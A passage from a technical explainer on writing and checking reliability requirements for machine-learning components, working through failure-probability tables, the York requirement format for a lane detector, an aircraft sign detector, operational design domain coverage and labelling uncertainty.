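This is the earlier sum, taken over ranges instead of individual inputs. A demand here is a reading above 70, so the shares add up to 1.

Suppose one room stays just above the threshold, and the shares from the lowest range to the highest are 0.80, 0.15 and 0.05. The total failure probability is about 0.00105, and nearly all of it comes from the lowest range. A second room heats up quickly, with shares of 0.20, 0.30 and 0.50, and its total is about 0.00038. The same network is almost three times as likely to fail on a demand in the first room as in the second.

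The two rooms' totals fall in different levels of the safety standard IEC 61508, which sorts safety functions that act on demand into four levels by their probability of dangerous failure. The first room's total falls in the second level, which covers probabilities from 0.001 up to 0.01, and the second room's falls in the stricter third level, which covers 0.0001 up to 0.001. Neither total is enough to assign the controller a level, because the levels apply to a whole safety function, including the sensor and the fan. But a supplier who could choose the shares could move the result from one level to the other without changing the network.

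The requirement should therefore specify the input profile. "The probability of failure on demand shall be below 0.001" is incomplete, since the same controller meets it in one room but not in the other.

For components that classify inputs, Dong, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance*, use a similar total called the probability of misclassification per random input. They point out that common measures of a whole network's robustness simply average over regions represented in its training data. Such an average also implies an input profile, though nobody chose it. If the developers collected equal numbers of readings from each range, the average applies to a room that spends equal time in each.

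The total is also uncertain. Adding up the weighted 95th percentiles gives about 0.00162 for the first room. This is slightly too pessimistic, because the estimates for all three ranges are unlikely to be too low at once. Analysts usually draw a random value from each beta distribution, compute the total, and repeat this thousands of times. The 95th percentile of those totals is about 0.00156.

### From a record to a requirement

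The completed table records what a test team found, and nothing in it can pass or fail. To turn it into a requirement, engineers have to add four things to each range before testing starts: a limit on the failure probability, a confidence level, a definition of failure and the assumed share of demands. An invented version for the room that heats up quickly might look like this:

| Thermistor reading | Failure | Limit | Confidence | Assumed share |
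|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 to 70 | Fan commanded on | 0.01 | 90% | All readings up to 70 |
| Above 70, up to 72 | No "on" command within one second | 0.002 | 95% | 0.20 of readings above 70 |
| Above 72, up to 75 | No "on" command within one second | 0.001 | 95% | 0.30 of readings above 70 |
| Above 75, up to 110 | No "on" command within one second | 0.0001 | 95% | 0.50 of readings above 70 |

A confidence of 95% means that, given the prior and the test results, there is at least a 95% probability that the true failure probability is below the limit. The team can check this by confirming that the 95th percentile of the posterior distribution is no higher than the limit. Because the posterior depends on the prior, the requirement should specify the prior too.

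The invented test results meet the limits for the two ranges between 70 and 75. They don't meet the limit for the highest range, even though the controller never failed there. The mean of 0.00005 is half the limit, but the 95th percentile of 0.00019 is almost twice it. The network may well be good enough, but the team hasn't tested it enough to show that. Twice as many tests without a failure would be enough. If the requirement had no confidence level, the team could have compared the mean with the limit and accepted the network.

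The row for readings up to 70 needs a separate total because running the fan unnecessarily mostly just wastes power. If nine readings in ten are below 70, needless starts could easily outnumber missed ones. A wasteful controller could then have the same combined figure as a dangerous one.

The limits should come from the harm that a failure could do, but a device that already does the job offers a useful comparison. The ventilation controller does the job of a bistable, a device whose output switches when a signal crosses a set point. The NRC report gives 55 failures in 102,094 demands for bistables in reactor protection systems, a mean failure probability of about 0.00054 per demand. The data come from 1984 to 1995, and most of the systems were analog. The invented network would fail less often than these bistables in the room that heats up quickly and more often in the room that hovers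 above 70.

The comparison works only for totals, because the bistable data aren't divided by input range. A network could beat the bistable overall and still be worse in the hottest conditions, which is a reason to keep a limit for each range as well as one for the total.

### Where to put the boundaries

Boundaries between ranges should go where the consequences of a failure change, such as the temperature at which equipment damage begins, and where the network's performance is likely to change, which for this controller is close to 70. The team should set them before testing. Otherwise someone could merge a range with many failures into a larger one with few, and the merged range might meet a limit that the original range didn't.

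Narrow ranges give more detail but need more tests. If the thermistor reports in steps of 0.1, the lowest range contains twenty possible readings, from 70.1 to 72.0. If each reading had its own row, each row would get 500 of the 10,000 tests. Even a row with no failures would have a 95th percentile of about 0.0038, well above the limit of 0.002.

The prior is also a problem here, because it adds half a failure to every row. Over twenty rows, it adds ten failures to the twelve observed. If the twenty readings are equally common, the estimate for the whole range rises from 0.00125 to 0.0022, although the test log hasn't changed. The team could use a weaker prior for each narrow row, but would have to justify it.

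Wide ranges can hide a dangerous fault. Suppose the network never starts the fan when the reading is above 90, and such readings make up one in 100,000 of the demands above 75. If this is the only fault in the highest range, the failure probability there is 0.00001, a tenth of the limit. The controller meets its requirement but always fails when the room is hottest. Tests probably wouldn't reveal the fault. If testers draw 10,000 inputs at random from the expected demands in that range, there is about a 90% chance that none is above 90.

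A separate row for readings above 90, with its own limit and tests, would expose this fault immediately. The relay that starts the fan at 80 regardless of the network's command would make the fault much less important. Both remedies depend on someone recognizing in advance that very high readings need special treatment. A similar fault between 73.4 and 73.6 would fall inside an ordinary range, so nobody would have a reason to give that interval its own row.

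### When the sensor is wrong

The ranges in the table apply to thermistor readings, but the equipment responds to the air temperature. A sensor error can move a demand into the wrong range or make it disappear.

Suppose that for the room that heats up quickly, 20%, 30% and 50% now describe how often the air temperature falls in each of the three ranges when it is above 70. Suppose also that the thermistor reads one range too low one time in ten. The readings then fall in the three ranges 21%, 32% and 45% of the time. In the remaining 2% of cases, the reading is 70 or below although the air is above 70.

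If the network's failure probability in each range stays the same, its own errors now leave the fan off in about 0.0004 of these cases, almost the same as before. But in the 2% of cases where the reading is too low to count as a demand, the controller responds correctly to the reading and leaves the fan off in a hot room. This happens fifty times as often as failures caused by the network's errors. Defining the ranges by readings makes sense for the network because the reading is all it receives from the thermistor. The thermistor then needs its own accuracy requirement, or the tables will omit the largest risk.

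Sensors also fail outright. The NRC report gives about 17 failures in 40,759 demands for temperature sensors and their transmitters in reactor protection systems, a mean failure probability of about 0.00043. If the thermistor failed that often, it would contribute slightly more to the total than the network does in this room. Reducing the network's failure probability from 0.00038 to 0.00001 would then cut the combined probability by less than half, so adding a second thermistor might be a better use of the effort.

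Valiaveedu suggests basing the network's test conditions on the sensor's reliability. This is sound advice for a network with several inputs. When the thermistor drifts low, the other sensors still read correctly, so the network receives combinations of readings that working sensors would never produce. The training data may include none of these combinations, so the network's failure probability in each range could rise. Testers can add realistic drift to one sensor at a time and re-estimate the failure probabilities.

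### Images and network traffic

Three ranges are enough to cover a thermistor because each reading is a single number. For twelve sensors with three ranges each, a table with one row per combination would need 531,441 rows. A table of pixel ranges for a camera image is infeasible, and it wouldn't be useful anyway, because a passing cloud changes almost every pixel without changing whether there is a pedestrian in the picture.

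Engineers can define the rows by conditions instead, such as the distance to the pedestrian, the amount of light and whether it is raining. The beta update and the weighted total work the same way for these rows. But someone has to label every test image with its conditions, and two images in the same row can still differ in other ways. A detector might do well at dusk on average but miss nearly everyone in a dark coat, and the table can't show this unless clothing is one of the conditions.

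Dong and colleagues consider small regions around individual inputs, within which the correct label should stay the same, and estimate how much of each region the network gets wrong. They then combine these estimates using the input profile. One of the practical difficulties they aim to address is scaling this method to inputs with many dimensions.

For a component that detects attacks in network traffic, engineers could define rows by protocol, message size and message rate, and measure each row's share from past traffic. But attackers can change those shares by choosing what they send. Suppose a detector misses one attack in a thousand on average because it always misses one rare type. An attacker who discovers this will send only that type, raising its share of attacks from 0.001 to 1. The limit therefore has to apply to the worst row rather than to the weighted total, and the rows have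 to be narrow enough that the type the detector always misses isn't averaged with the types it catches.

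## How can a functional requirement be written as a sentence and traced to a hazard?

The ventilation table's limit of 0.0001 for readings above 75 is invented. On a real project, a reviewer would ask why 0.0001 is low enough, and the table has no column for the justification. Engineers justify such a limit by tracing it to a hazard and to how often people will tolerate that hazard. *Assuring the Safety of Machine Learning for Pedestrian Detection* gives the example of a vehicle that must identify every stop sign in a town early enough to stop comfortably. It is difficult to turn that into requirements for a model's accuracy or training data, and authors rarely explain how such requirements follow from the safety of the whole vehicle.

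Shahbeigi and colleagues at the University of York tried to write functional requirements for the highway lane detector described earlier and trace them to a hazard. They propose a format for the requirement sentence, then try to derive accuracy figures for the network from a limit on lane departures. The format is useful, but several of the figures don't follow from the higher-level figures they are based on.

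### The slots in the sentence

The York format extends the template used in FRET, NASA's requirements tool:

`[{context}] [condition] [metric] SHALL [relation] [acceptance criteria] [input number] [probability of failure] [confidence]`

Here is each slot with an invented entry for the ventilation controller:

| Slot | What goes in it | Ventilation example |
|---|---|---|
| Context | The part of the operational design domain (ODD) where the requirement applies | In an equipment room that heats up quickly, |
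| Condition | The situation in which the component has to perform | when the reading is above 75, |
| Metric | A measurable quantity linked to the output | the number of readings without an "on" command |
| Relation | How the metric compares with the limit | SHALL not exceed |
| Acceptance criterion | The limit | 1 |
| Input number | The run of inputs over which the metric applies | in any 60 consecutive readings, |
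| Probability of failure | How likely a violation may be | with a probability of failure below 0.0001, |
| Confidence | How certain the claim must be | at 95% confidence. |

The entries in the last column form a complete sentence when read from top to bottom. The context and condition serve much the same purpose as the preconditions and trigger in EARS, the Rolls-Royce templates. The context also links the requirement to the ODD, so a reader knows where the requirement stops applying.

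The metric, relation and criterion replace the "system response" in the EARS sentence. The writer has to choose a limit for the metric, and a component's measured value can miss that limit by a little or a lot. The lane detector that was always two metres off satisfied the original EARS sentence, but it would fail a requirement that its lateral error shall not exceed 0.66 metres.

The input number lets a writer tolerate isolated errors but forbid runs of them. The ventilation sentence, for example, accepts one missed reading in a minute but counts two as a failure. FRET already has a timing field, and Mavridou and colleagues have added a probability to it. The York format's main contribution is combining a measured quantity, a window, a probability and a confidence in one sentence.

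The confidence slot is the least settled. Shahbeigi and colleagues describe it both as how often the condition must hold, such as always or at least 90% of the time, and as the uncertainty about the requirement. "At least 90% of the time" is a second failure rate, in addition to the probability. The 95% in the ventilation sentence is a degree of certainty about the limit, as in the earlier ventilation table. If a requirement combined a probability of 0.0001 with a confidence of 90%, one team could read it as permitting failure in one case in ten and another as permitting it in one case in 10,000. Shahbeigi and colleagues leave this slot to later work.

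The format also has no slot for the unit of exposure or the input profile. Without a unit, the 0.0001 in the ventilation sentence could apply to each minute, each hour or each episode of overheating. A limit per minute permits about sixty times as many failures as the same limit per hour. A writer can add the unit and the profile by hand, for instance by writing "per hour above 75" and naming a profile in the context.

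### From a lane departure to a network

Automated lane centring steers a vehicle continuously to keep it within its lane. NHTSA, the US road-safety agency, analysed the hazards of a generic system and identified five safety goals for the whole vehicle. The York case study follows one hazard, in which the car unintentionally leaves its lane or collides with something. A camera sends images to a learned lane detector, a tracker uses the detected markings to estimate how far the car is from the centre of the lane, and a controller steers. The car is 1.8 metres wide and travels at a constant 31 metres per second (about 112 km/h) in a lane 3.7 metres wide.

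Shahbeigi and colleagues derive requirements at four levels:

| Level | Requirement |
|---|---|
| Vehicle | The car stays within a safe drivable area, with a failure probability below 10⁻⁸ per hour |
| Perception | A lateral error above 0.66 m lasts for at most 143 frames in a row, and the permitted probability of a longer one is 4.7×10⁻⁹ per hour; the tracker does not extrapolate from old markings for more than 0.94 seconds |
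| Lane detector | Four requirements, covering position errors, false detections, missed markings and long gaps |
| Network | Accuracy of at least 0.889; recall above 0.910; precision above 0.995; average squared position error below "0.66 m" |

A probability of 10⁻⁸ per hour means about one failure in 100 million hours of driving. The perception requirement uses just under half of that budget, which the team divided using published failure rates for automated vehicle components. The 0.66 metres comes from a calculation of the safe drivable area. For comparison, a car centred in this lane has 0.95 metres on each side. The detector's requirement limits gaps to fewer than 94 consecutive frames, which matches the 0.94 seconds if the camera takes 100 frames a second. At that rate, 143 frames last 1.43 seconds, during which the car travels 44 metres.

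The four requirements on the lane detector address different kinds of error. The detector can cause the car to be pulled sideways if it invents a marking, misses one, or places one closer to the car than it really is. Placing a marking too far away is less dangerous. The requirement on false detections includes a threshold of 30 cm so that road debris and fragments of worn paint don't count as lane markings. The team expects to adjust this figure after testing. The requirement on gaps counts frames in which the detector correctly reports no marking, because the car has nothing to follow if the paint has worn away.

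Requirements like these cover only the errors that someone thought to list. *The missing link* (2021), which sets out a safety argument for perception in automated driving, makes the completeness of that list an explicit claim. For each hazardous situation, engineers must show that the list includes every misperception that could cause a crash. If none of the listed misperceptions occurs during a drive in that situation, the probability of a crash caused by misperception must be zero.

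The network's requirements use standard measures from machine learning. Each frame counts as a true positive (TP) if the network correctly detects a marking, a true negative (TN) if it correctly reports none, a false positive (FP) if it reports a marking that isn't there, and a false negative (FN) if it misses one. The three measures are:

- accuracy = (TP + TN) / all frames
- recall = TP / (TP + FN)
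- precision = TP / (TP + FP)

A requirement has to specify what counts as one item. In the lane-detection metrics that *LSM* (2024) describes, the items are pixels, and a detected pixel is correct if it lies within about 10 to 30 pixels of the marking. A network could score very differently on pixels and on frames, so a figure of 0.889 is hard to interpret unless the requirement states which of the two is being counted.

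These measures are also only weakly connected to harm. Shahbeigi and Hawkins (2025), in *Specifying Safety Requirements for Machine Learning Components in Autonomous Systems*, warn that high recall doesn't by itself make operation safe, because safety also depends on where and when the misses happen.

When deriving the accuracy figure, Shahbeigi and colleagues account for the tendency of errors to come in runs, since whatever causes an error in one frame will probably still be in view a hundredth of a second later. They start with a failure probability for a single frame, increase it by 5% for each further frame, and require the cumulative probability over 143 frames to stay below 6×10⁻¹⁰. This gives a failure probability below 0.027 per frame, or an accuracy of at least 0.973. They then choose 0.889 instead, calling it a practical lower bound after balancing the result against "architectural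 mitigations and offline validation results".

For gaps, the team calculates that frames with no detection may make up at most 0.798 of the total. It then derives the thresholds for recall and precision from combinations of errors within both limits, 0.027 and 0.798.

### Checking the figures

None of the calculations in this part appears in the York paper, but a reader can repeat them from its published figures. The paper doesn't print its growth formula. The following one reproduces its result, with P as the failure probability for a single frame:

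P × (P × 1.05) × (P × 1.05²) × … × (P × 1.05¹⁴²) = 6×10⁻¹⁰

Solving for P gives 0.027. Each factor should be the probability that the network fails on a frame, given that it has failed on all the previous ones. But the factors exceed 1, the maximum for a probability, from the 76th frame onward and reach 27.5 at the last. The first 75 factors multiply to about 10⁻⁵⁹, and the 68 invalid ones raise the product to 6×10⁻¹⁰.

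As a result, the safety target has almost no influence on the limit on P. Replacing 6×10⁻¹⁰ with 1, which would allow the car to fail every time, would raise the limit only from 0.027 to 0.031. The limit depends almost entirely on the 5% growth rate, which the paper doesn't justify with data.

Other assumptions about how errors persist give very different limits:

| Assumption | Largest permitted P |
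|---|---|
| The probability grows by 5% a frame, as published | 0.027 |
| The probability grows by 5% a frame but stops at 1 | 0.24 |
| Each frame fails independently of the others | 0.86 |
| Every failure, once it starts, lasts for 143 frames | 6×10⁻¹⁰ |

The published limit is stricter than the corrected one in the second row, so the mistake is a conservative one. But the published limit is far too lenient if failures behave as in the last row. Shahbeigi and colleagues recognize that a blind spot in the network can produce failures that are certain to persist. They say that developers must eliminate such failures and must repeat the safety process if they see any reproducible failure in validation. Taken literally, this rule would reject every candidate, because a network with fixed weights that fails on an image will fail on it every time. An accuracy of 0.889 allows about one frame in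 nine to be such a failure. The team presumably means sustained failures with a recognizable trigger, in which case the requirement should define them.

The step from 4.7×10⁻⁹ per hour to 6×10⁻¹⁰ over 143 frames is also missing. At 100 frames a second, an hour contains about 2,500 separate stretches of 143 frames. If each failed with probability 6×10⁻¹⁰, the total would be about 1.5×10⁻⁶ per hour, roughly 320 times the perception limit. The team may have had a reason for the conversion, such as counting only some stretches as hazardous, but it leaves the full derivations to a later paper. A slot for the unit of exposure would reveal this kind of gap.

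The derivation treats errors as persistent when it sets the limit of 0.027 on wrong detections, but as independent when it sets the limit of 0.798 on frames without a detection. The second limit equals (6×10⁻¹⁰)^(1/94), a formula that is correct only if each frame is independent of the others. The growth formula for 94 frames would have given 0.083.

The chosen accuracy of 0.889 permits a failure probability of 0.111 per frame, about four times the calculated limit. Putting 0.111 into the growth formula gives about 10⁷⁸, which is not a valid probability. The mitigations might compensate, since a good tracker can ignore many bad frames, but the paper gives no figure for how much they help.

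The accuracy requirement also has no effect if testers measure all three quantities on the same frames. Any network that meets the recall and precision thresholds has an accuracy of at least 0.906, whatever proportion of frames contain markings. Such a network could still be wrong on 9.4% of frames, although the team derived the two thresholds partly from a limit of 2.7%.

The position requirement sets a limit in metres on a mean squared error, which has units of square metres. If the team meant 0.66 square metres, the root-mean-square error could be 0.81 metres, above the 0.66 metres allowed at the perception level. A limit of about 0.44 square metres would match the perception-level limit. Even then, the average could stay within the limit despite a short run of large errors.

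Averages cause the most serious problem in the chain. Suppose a test drive lasts 10,000 frames, or 100 seconds, and every frame shows lane markings. The network misses the markings in 150 consecutive frames and detects them accurately in all the others. Its accuracy and recall are both 0.985 and its precision is 1, so it passes every requirement on the network. Yet the car has gone 1.5 seconds without a detected marking, and the tracker may extrapolate for only 0.94 seconds. The lane detector's requirement on gaps would catch this, but the paper traces that requirement to recall, precision and position error, and none of these limits the length of a gap.

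These problems don't affect the sentence format or the upper part of the chain. Engineers can test an error of 0.66 metres lasting 1.43 seconds in a simulator or on a track, and such an error is clearly connected to leaving the lane. The last step, from the lane detector to the network, is the weak one. A car whose network has an accuracy of 0.889 might still meet the target of 10⁻⁸ per hour, but the derivation gives no reason to think so. Shahbeigi and Hawkins argue that traceability requires justifying why the lower-level requirements are sufficient, as well as linking them to the higher-level ones. The case study provides the links but does not yet adequately justify the numbers.

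The last step could be repaired within the same format. A requirement on the network could use the number of consecutive frames without a detection as its metric, set the limit at 94, and take its probability of failure from the hourly budget. Testers would then have to examine runs of frames from real drives, and a network that missed 150 in a row would fail.

### A shorter chain from aviation

*Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance* (Pai, 2025) derives requirements for a neural network that detects "No Entry" signs while an aircraft taxis. The network processes video from a forward-facing camera, and the system warns the crew when the aircraft approaches a sign. The pilots remain the main safeguard, so the safety assessment classes a missing or false warning as a minor failure, for which US guidance allows a probability of 10⁻³ per flight hour.

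Aviation engineers normally assign failure probabilities only to hardware. For software, they use levels of development rigour, because the guidelines deliberately avoid software failure probabilities. Pai departs from this by adding the network's errors to a fault tree, a diagram of how part failures combine to cause a system failure. He justifies it with the same sum over inputs that defines the probability of failure on demand. His fault tree uses a budget from an earlier study, 4×10⁻⁴ per flight for missed signs. This budget is halved, partly because a flight encounters two signs on average, to give 2×10⁻⁴ per taxi operation, or in effect per sign.

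The system must detect a sign from up to 85 metres away, at a taxiing speed of up to 15.4 metres per second. A pilot takes three seconds to react, during which the aircraft covers 46 metres, and it needs another 20 metres to stop. That leaves about 19 metres, or 1.2 seconds, for detection. The network examines 12 images in that time, and ordinary software confirms a sign if the network detects it in at least six.

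The system therefore misses a sign if the network misses it in seven or more of the 12 images. If p is the probability of a miss in one image and the images are independent, the probability of missing the sign is:

P(sign missed) = Σ C(12, i) · pⁱ · (1−p)¹²⁻ⁱ, for i from 7 to 12

Here C(12, i) is the number of ways to choose which i of the 12 images contain the misses. The result equals 2×10⁻⁴ when p is about 0.124. To leave a margin, Pai requires p to be at most 0.1, which means a recall of at least 0.9. At 0.1, the formula gives about 5×10⁻⁵, a quarter of the budget.

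This chain uses both kinds of requirement. The rule that six detections confirm a sign is an operability requirement, which a tester can check in a few lines of code. The limit of 0.1 is a functional requirement on the network. Neither would be enough alone, and the limit depends on the rule, because if the software needed more detections to confirm a sign, the network would have to miss fewer images.

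A less convincing additional requirement in Pai limits the proportion of misses in any set of 12 images to 0.187, which allows two misses but not three. A network that misses each image independently with probability 0.1 would have three or more misses in about 11% of sets. It would therefore meet the recall requirement but regularly violate this one, even though the confirmation rule allows up to six misses.

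The larger weakness is that the method treats consecutive images as independent. They show the same sign from slightly different distances, so a network that misses a faded or partly hidden sign in one image will probably miss it in the next. Pai accepts that the images aren't independent but defends the method on two grounds. First, he argues that random behaviour falls between always being right and always being wrong, so requirements derived from it are a tolerable worst case. Second, he uses the assumption only to set the requirements, which testers must then verify on real sequences of images.

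The defence based on random behaviour fails. Suppose the network misses one sign in ten in all 12 images and detects the rest in every image. Its recall is 0.9, as required, but it fails to warn the crew at one sign in ten, which is 500 times the limit. If the network instead always misses only one sign in a thousand, perhaps because of an unusual background, and misses images of the other signs independently so that its overall recall is 0.9, it fails to warn the crew at about one sign in 950. That is still more than five times the limit, and it can't be detected from the recall figure.

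The point about verification holds as long as testers check the limit of 2×10⁻⁴ per sign directly, as well as the recall. To check that limit, they have to count signs approached rather than images processed. Pai calculates that testers need at least 26,393 independent images to keep the measured error rate within 0.012 of the true rate with a probability of 0.999. Thousands of images of the same few signs would not be independent.

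The example also covers only taxiing where a sign is present. It assumes that the camera works properly and that nothing else in view looks like a "No Entry" sign. Pai acknowledges that leaving out false positives makes the current requirements too optimistic, and plans to include false positives later.

The York and aircraft derivations both depend on assumptions about how errors cluster. In *Efficient Determination of Safety Requirements for Perception Systems*, Katz, Corso and colleagues (2023) instead simulate the complete system and search for the levels of perception performance at which it remains safe. They demonstrate the method on an aircraft that uses a camera to avoid collisions. In the simulator, a missed detection affects how the aircraft moves and therefore what the camera sees next, so engineers don't have to guess how much error the rest of the system can tolerate. They still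 have to give the simulated camera realistic errors. If they make each miss independent of the last, the results will be too optimistic, as the formula's are.

### Covering the whole operational design domain

The York accuracy figures apply to one example set of driving conditions. To extend them, Shahbeigi and colleagues divide the ODD into partial operational domains (PODs), subsets that each describe a particular situation. The first might be a highway in sunshine. Engineers derive the network's requirements for that POD, then create the next by changing one condition, such as sunshine to rain. They continue until the PODs together cover every condition in the ODD that matters to the network.

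The team represents each POD as a tree of attributes, with branches for scenery, weather, other traffic and so on. Merging the sunny and rainy PODs produces a tree that allows either kind of weather. Safety engineers, machine-learning engineers and driving experts jointly decide which attributes belong in the tree. They include road surface because it affects how well the network detects markings, but they may leave out air temperature. They record the attributes they leave out so a reviewer can check those decisions against the full ODD. If a new POD shows that an omitted attribute matters, they update the tree and the requirements.

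Each requirement on the network then lists the PODs where it applies. This list serves the same purpose as the separate limits for each range of thermistor readings. For example, a network with an accuracy of 0.95 in sunshine and 0.60 in rain would average 0.915 if a tenth of the test frames showed rain and the rest sunshine. It would pass a limit of 0.889 on average accuracy but fail the same limit in the rainy POD.

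In this scheme, robustness means continuing to meet the performance requirements as conditions vary, whereas AMLAS, York's earlier process for assuring learned components, suggests developing robustness requirements separately. As in this scheme, Pai sees no firm line between performance and robustness. He attributes failures on unusual or distorted inputs to an inadequate description of the ODD, and proposes dividing the network's permitted error rate between those failures and all others.

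Covering the ODD requires examining combinations of conditions, not just each condition in the merged tree. Suppose engineers examine three PODs: sunshine by day, rain by day, and clear weather at night. The merged tree lists every kind of weather and every time of day, but nobody has examined rain at night, when wet roads reflect headlights and markings are hard to see. A check that compares lists of attributes would miss this gap. Checking combinations is harder, because twenty attributes with only two values each produce more than a million. Stefani, Christensen and colleagues (2026) report in *From High-Dimensional Spaces to Verifiable ODD Coverage for Safety-Critical AI-based Systems* that European aviation guidelines already require complete coverage of the ODD, and that existing methods struggle when there are many parameters.

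PODs also leave open how to apply the hourly target. The vehicle requirement sets a limit of 10⁻⁸ per hour under all conditions in the ODD. If the limit applies separately in each POD, the car must meet the same hourly limit in heavy rain as in sunshine. If it applies to the average over all driving, a higher failure rate in rain may be acceptable, but engineers can't calculate that average without an input profile that gives each POD's share of driving hours.

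## What can be specified when the concept itself has no exact definition?

Every limit so far depends on someone being able to tell a correct output from a wrong one. For the ventilation controller, checking the reading is enough. A pedestrian detector is harder to judge, because no rule separates every pedestrian from everything else. A wheelchair user, a child on an adult's shoulders and a cyclist pushing a bicycle probably all count as pedestrians. A shop-window mannequin doesn't, although it fits most written descriptions of a pedestrian better than they do. Shahbeigi and Hawkins call "pedestrian" an inherently unspecifiable concept.

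Intrusion detection is also difficult because the log may not show who typed the password or whether that person had permission, and a login's legitimacy depends on both. A thief who logs in from the employee's home city can produce the same record as the employee. Some cases have no clear answer even when all the facts are known, such as when an employee lends a colleague her password to finish a job.

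### Who decides what counts as an error

Testers can't apply an operability requirement such as "the car shall brake for every pedestrian" to a person on a scooter until someone decides whether that person is a pedestrian. A failure probability has the same weakness. It depends on w(x), which in the earlier notation is 1 when the component gets input x wrong, and someone has to judge which inputs those are. Labellers do this for images, and investigators do it for logins, often weeks later. If an employee and a thief produce identical records, even a frozen detector is right about one and wrong about the other, so w(x) for that record is a fraction.

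In a hypothetical test of 10,000 images, labellers agree that 9,000 show pedestrians and disagree about the other 1,000. The detector misses 9 of the agreed images and 100 of the disputed ones. The failure probability is 0.0109 if the disputed images count as pedestrians and 0.001 if the team excludes them. Excluding them may be reasonable, but the team has to write the exclusion into the requirement in advance and limit the size of the disputed group, because developers could otherwise move every hard case into it.

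The same person may also label the same item differently at different times. Shahbeigi and Hawkins describe an experiment in which people labelled a set of web pages twice, four weeks apart. On average, only 81% of the second labels matched the first. They credit the experiment to Kulesza, Amershi and colleagues (2014), in *Structured Labeling for Facilitating Concept Evolution in Machine Learning*, although they date that paper to 2019. Kulesza and colleagues use "concept evolution" to mean a change in a labeller's idea of a category, which can make the labels inconsistent.

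If each label is a yes-or-no decision, and a labeller with one settled opinion departs from it at random, then 81% implies that about 11% of the labels in each session are wrong. A perfect component tested against one session would therefore appear to fail about 11% of the time. Concept evolution makes this worse, because the labeller has no settled opinion to depart from. Street images are probably easier to label than web pages, so the 81% may not apply to them. But even if only one label in a hundred were wrong, label errors would be ten times as common as the failures of a component that fails one time in a thousand.

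Random labelling mistakes usually make a good component look worse than it is, but a blind spot that labellers share can make a component look better than it is. If labellers overlook people lying in the road in both the training and test images, the network learns to do the same, and the test counts each miss as correct.

Chang, Amershi and Kamar (2017), in *Revolt*, note that comprehensive labelling guidelines are often prohibitive to create, even for seemingly simple concepts. When guidelines are incomplete, even careful workers may interpret a concept differently, so screening out poor workers doesn't solve the problem. Kulesza and colleagues instead built labelling tools that help people define and refine a concept as they work. In five experiments, including a controlled lab study, people labelled more consistently with these tools than with ordinary labelling. But consistent labels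 can still be wrong, for example when a labeller always leaves out wheelchair users.

Rueß and Burton use the term "semantic gap" for the difference between what people intend a system to do and what its specification states. They identify one cause as handing the system decisions that used to depend on human intuition or ethical judgement. A team can sometimes narrow the gap by avoiding the concept that is hard to define. If a car only has to stop for things in its path, the requirement can cover any object taller than 30 cm within 10 metres, which a laser scanner and ordinary code can detect. The car will then also brake for cardboard boxes. This solution doesn't work for software that has to predict where an object will go next, because the software must distinguish a pedestrian, who may step off the kerb, from a box.

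### Properties that don't need a definition

Engineers can still write a partial specification, a list of properties the component must have. Shahbeigi and Hawkins credit Salay and Czarnecki with proposing this approach for learned components. Here are four kinds of property, with invented examples for a pedestrian detector:

| Kind of property | Example | What it fails to catch |
|---|---|---|
| Necessary condition | Anything the detector reports as a pedestrian is under 2.5 metres tall | Dogs, bins and postboxes reported as pedestrians |
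| Sufficient condition | The detector reports every standing figure with a visible head, torso, two arms and two legs | Missed wheelchair users and people half hidden by cars |
| Invariance | Shifting the image one pixel to the right doesn't change the answer | A detector that never reports anyone |
| Consistency between frames | A reported pedestrian moves at most 1 metre over the ground in a tenth of a second | A person missed in every frame |

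Each row is a pass-or-fail rule, so a partial specification is a set of operability requirements for a task that has no complete specification. The rules have to be applied together, because a detector that never reports anyone satisfies every row except the sufficient condition. A detector that reports every object under 2.5 metres tall satisfies both the necessary and the sufficient condition. Many objects, including wheelchair users and dogs, meet the necessary condition but not the sufficient one, so neither condition determines whether the detector should report them. The network's training determines how it handles these cases, so the team still needs a functional requirement for them.

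Some of these properties are easy to check. A tester can shift a million images by one pixel and compare the answers without knowing what any image shows. The car can also check a height limit while driving, if another sensor measures the height.

Others are harder to check. The sufficient condition defines a standing figure using "arm" and "torso", but for a component that receives only pixels, these words are as hard to define as "pedestrian". Shahbeigi and Hawkins recommend descriptions closer to the sensor data, such as a wireframe of the body and its joints, and report that this has worked in earlier pedestrian detectors. But the software that fits a wireframe to an image is often itself learned from examples, so the check may depend on a second learned component with its own failure probability.

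Many plausible properties also have exceptions. A rule that the same person can't log in from London and Sydney within ten minutes seems sound until an employee's virtual private network makes her appear to be somewhere else. A login that breaks the rule is a good reason to ask for a second form of identification, but it doesn't prove an intrusion. Shahbeigi and Hawkins acknowledge that it is hard to tell when a partial specification is sufficient, and they expect monitoring in service to cover some of what it leaves out.

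### Using people as the reference

People can recognize a pedestrian without being able to define one. *If a Human Can See It, So Should Your System* (Hu, Salay and colleagues, 2022) uses that ability as the standard. If a change to an image doesn't alter a person's decision, it shouldn't alter the component's decision either.

They started from a checklist of hazards for computer vision and kept 954 of its 1,470 entries. For their experiments they chose eight kinds of image change, including blur, frost and altered brightness. They then needed a common scale for how badly a change degrades a picture. Pixel differences don't work well, because brightening a dark picture can help a viewer while brightening a bright one makes objects harder to see. They used an existing image-quality score called Visual Information Fidelity (VIF), which is 1 when the changed picture is as good as the original.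 The visual change is:

Δv = 1 − VIF

If the change is invisible to people or improves the picture, Δv is 0. About 2,000 people took part in experiments on recognizing cars in the changed images. From the results, Hu and colleagues estimated how much change people can tolerate, and used those estimates as limits. They wrote two requirements for frost:

- The component's accuracy should not fall while Δv is at most 0.84.
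- The component should keep giving the answers it gave for the original images while Δv is at most 0.91.

Testers need correct labels to check the first requirement. The second compares the component only with itself, so they can check it without deciding what the images show.

Hu and colleagues checked 13 pre-trained image classifiers and found reliability gaps that existing methods had missed. Those methods mostly test changes that people can barely see. ResNet50, one of the classifiers, failed to recognize the car in three of the paper's example images, although people recognize it easily.

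The main weakness of both requirements is that they only compare a component's behaviour before and after the image changes. A classifier that is right 60% of the time on both clear and frosted images satisfies the accuracy requirement, while one that drops from 99% to 98% violates it, although it is far better in both conditions. Similarly, a component can satisfy the requirement to keep its answer by giving the same wrong answer before and after the change. The safety case therefore also needs a minimum level of performance traced to a hazard.

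The limit of human tolerance is not a safety limit. The accuracy requirement doesn't apply when frost pushes Δv above 0.84, but the car still has to respond. Recognizing a car in a still picture also differs from noticing one while driving. Hu and colleagues excluded hazards that develop over time, so a detector could meet their requirements on single images and still miss a pedestrian in every other frame of a video.

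The format works only for tasks that people do well. An analyst can't tell from a login record whether an employee or a thief logged in, so human performance can't serve as a baseline.

### The dataset as part of the specification

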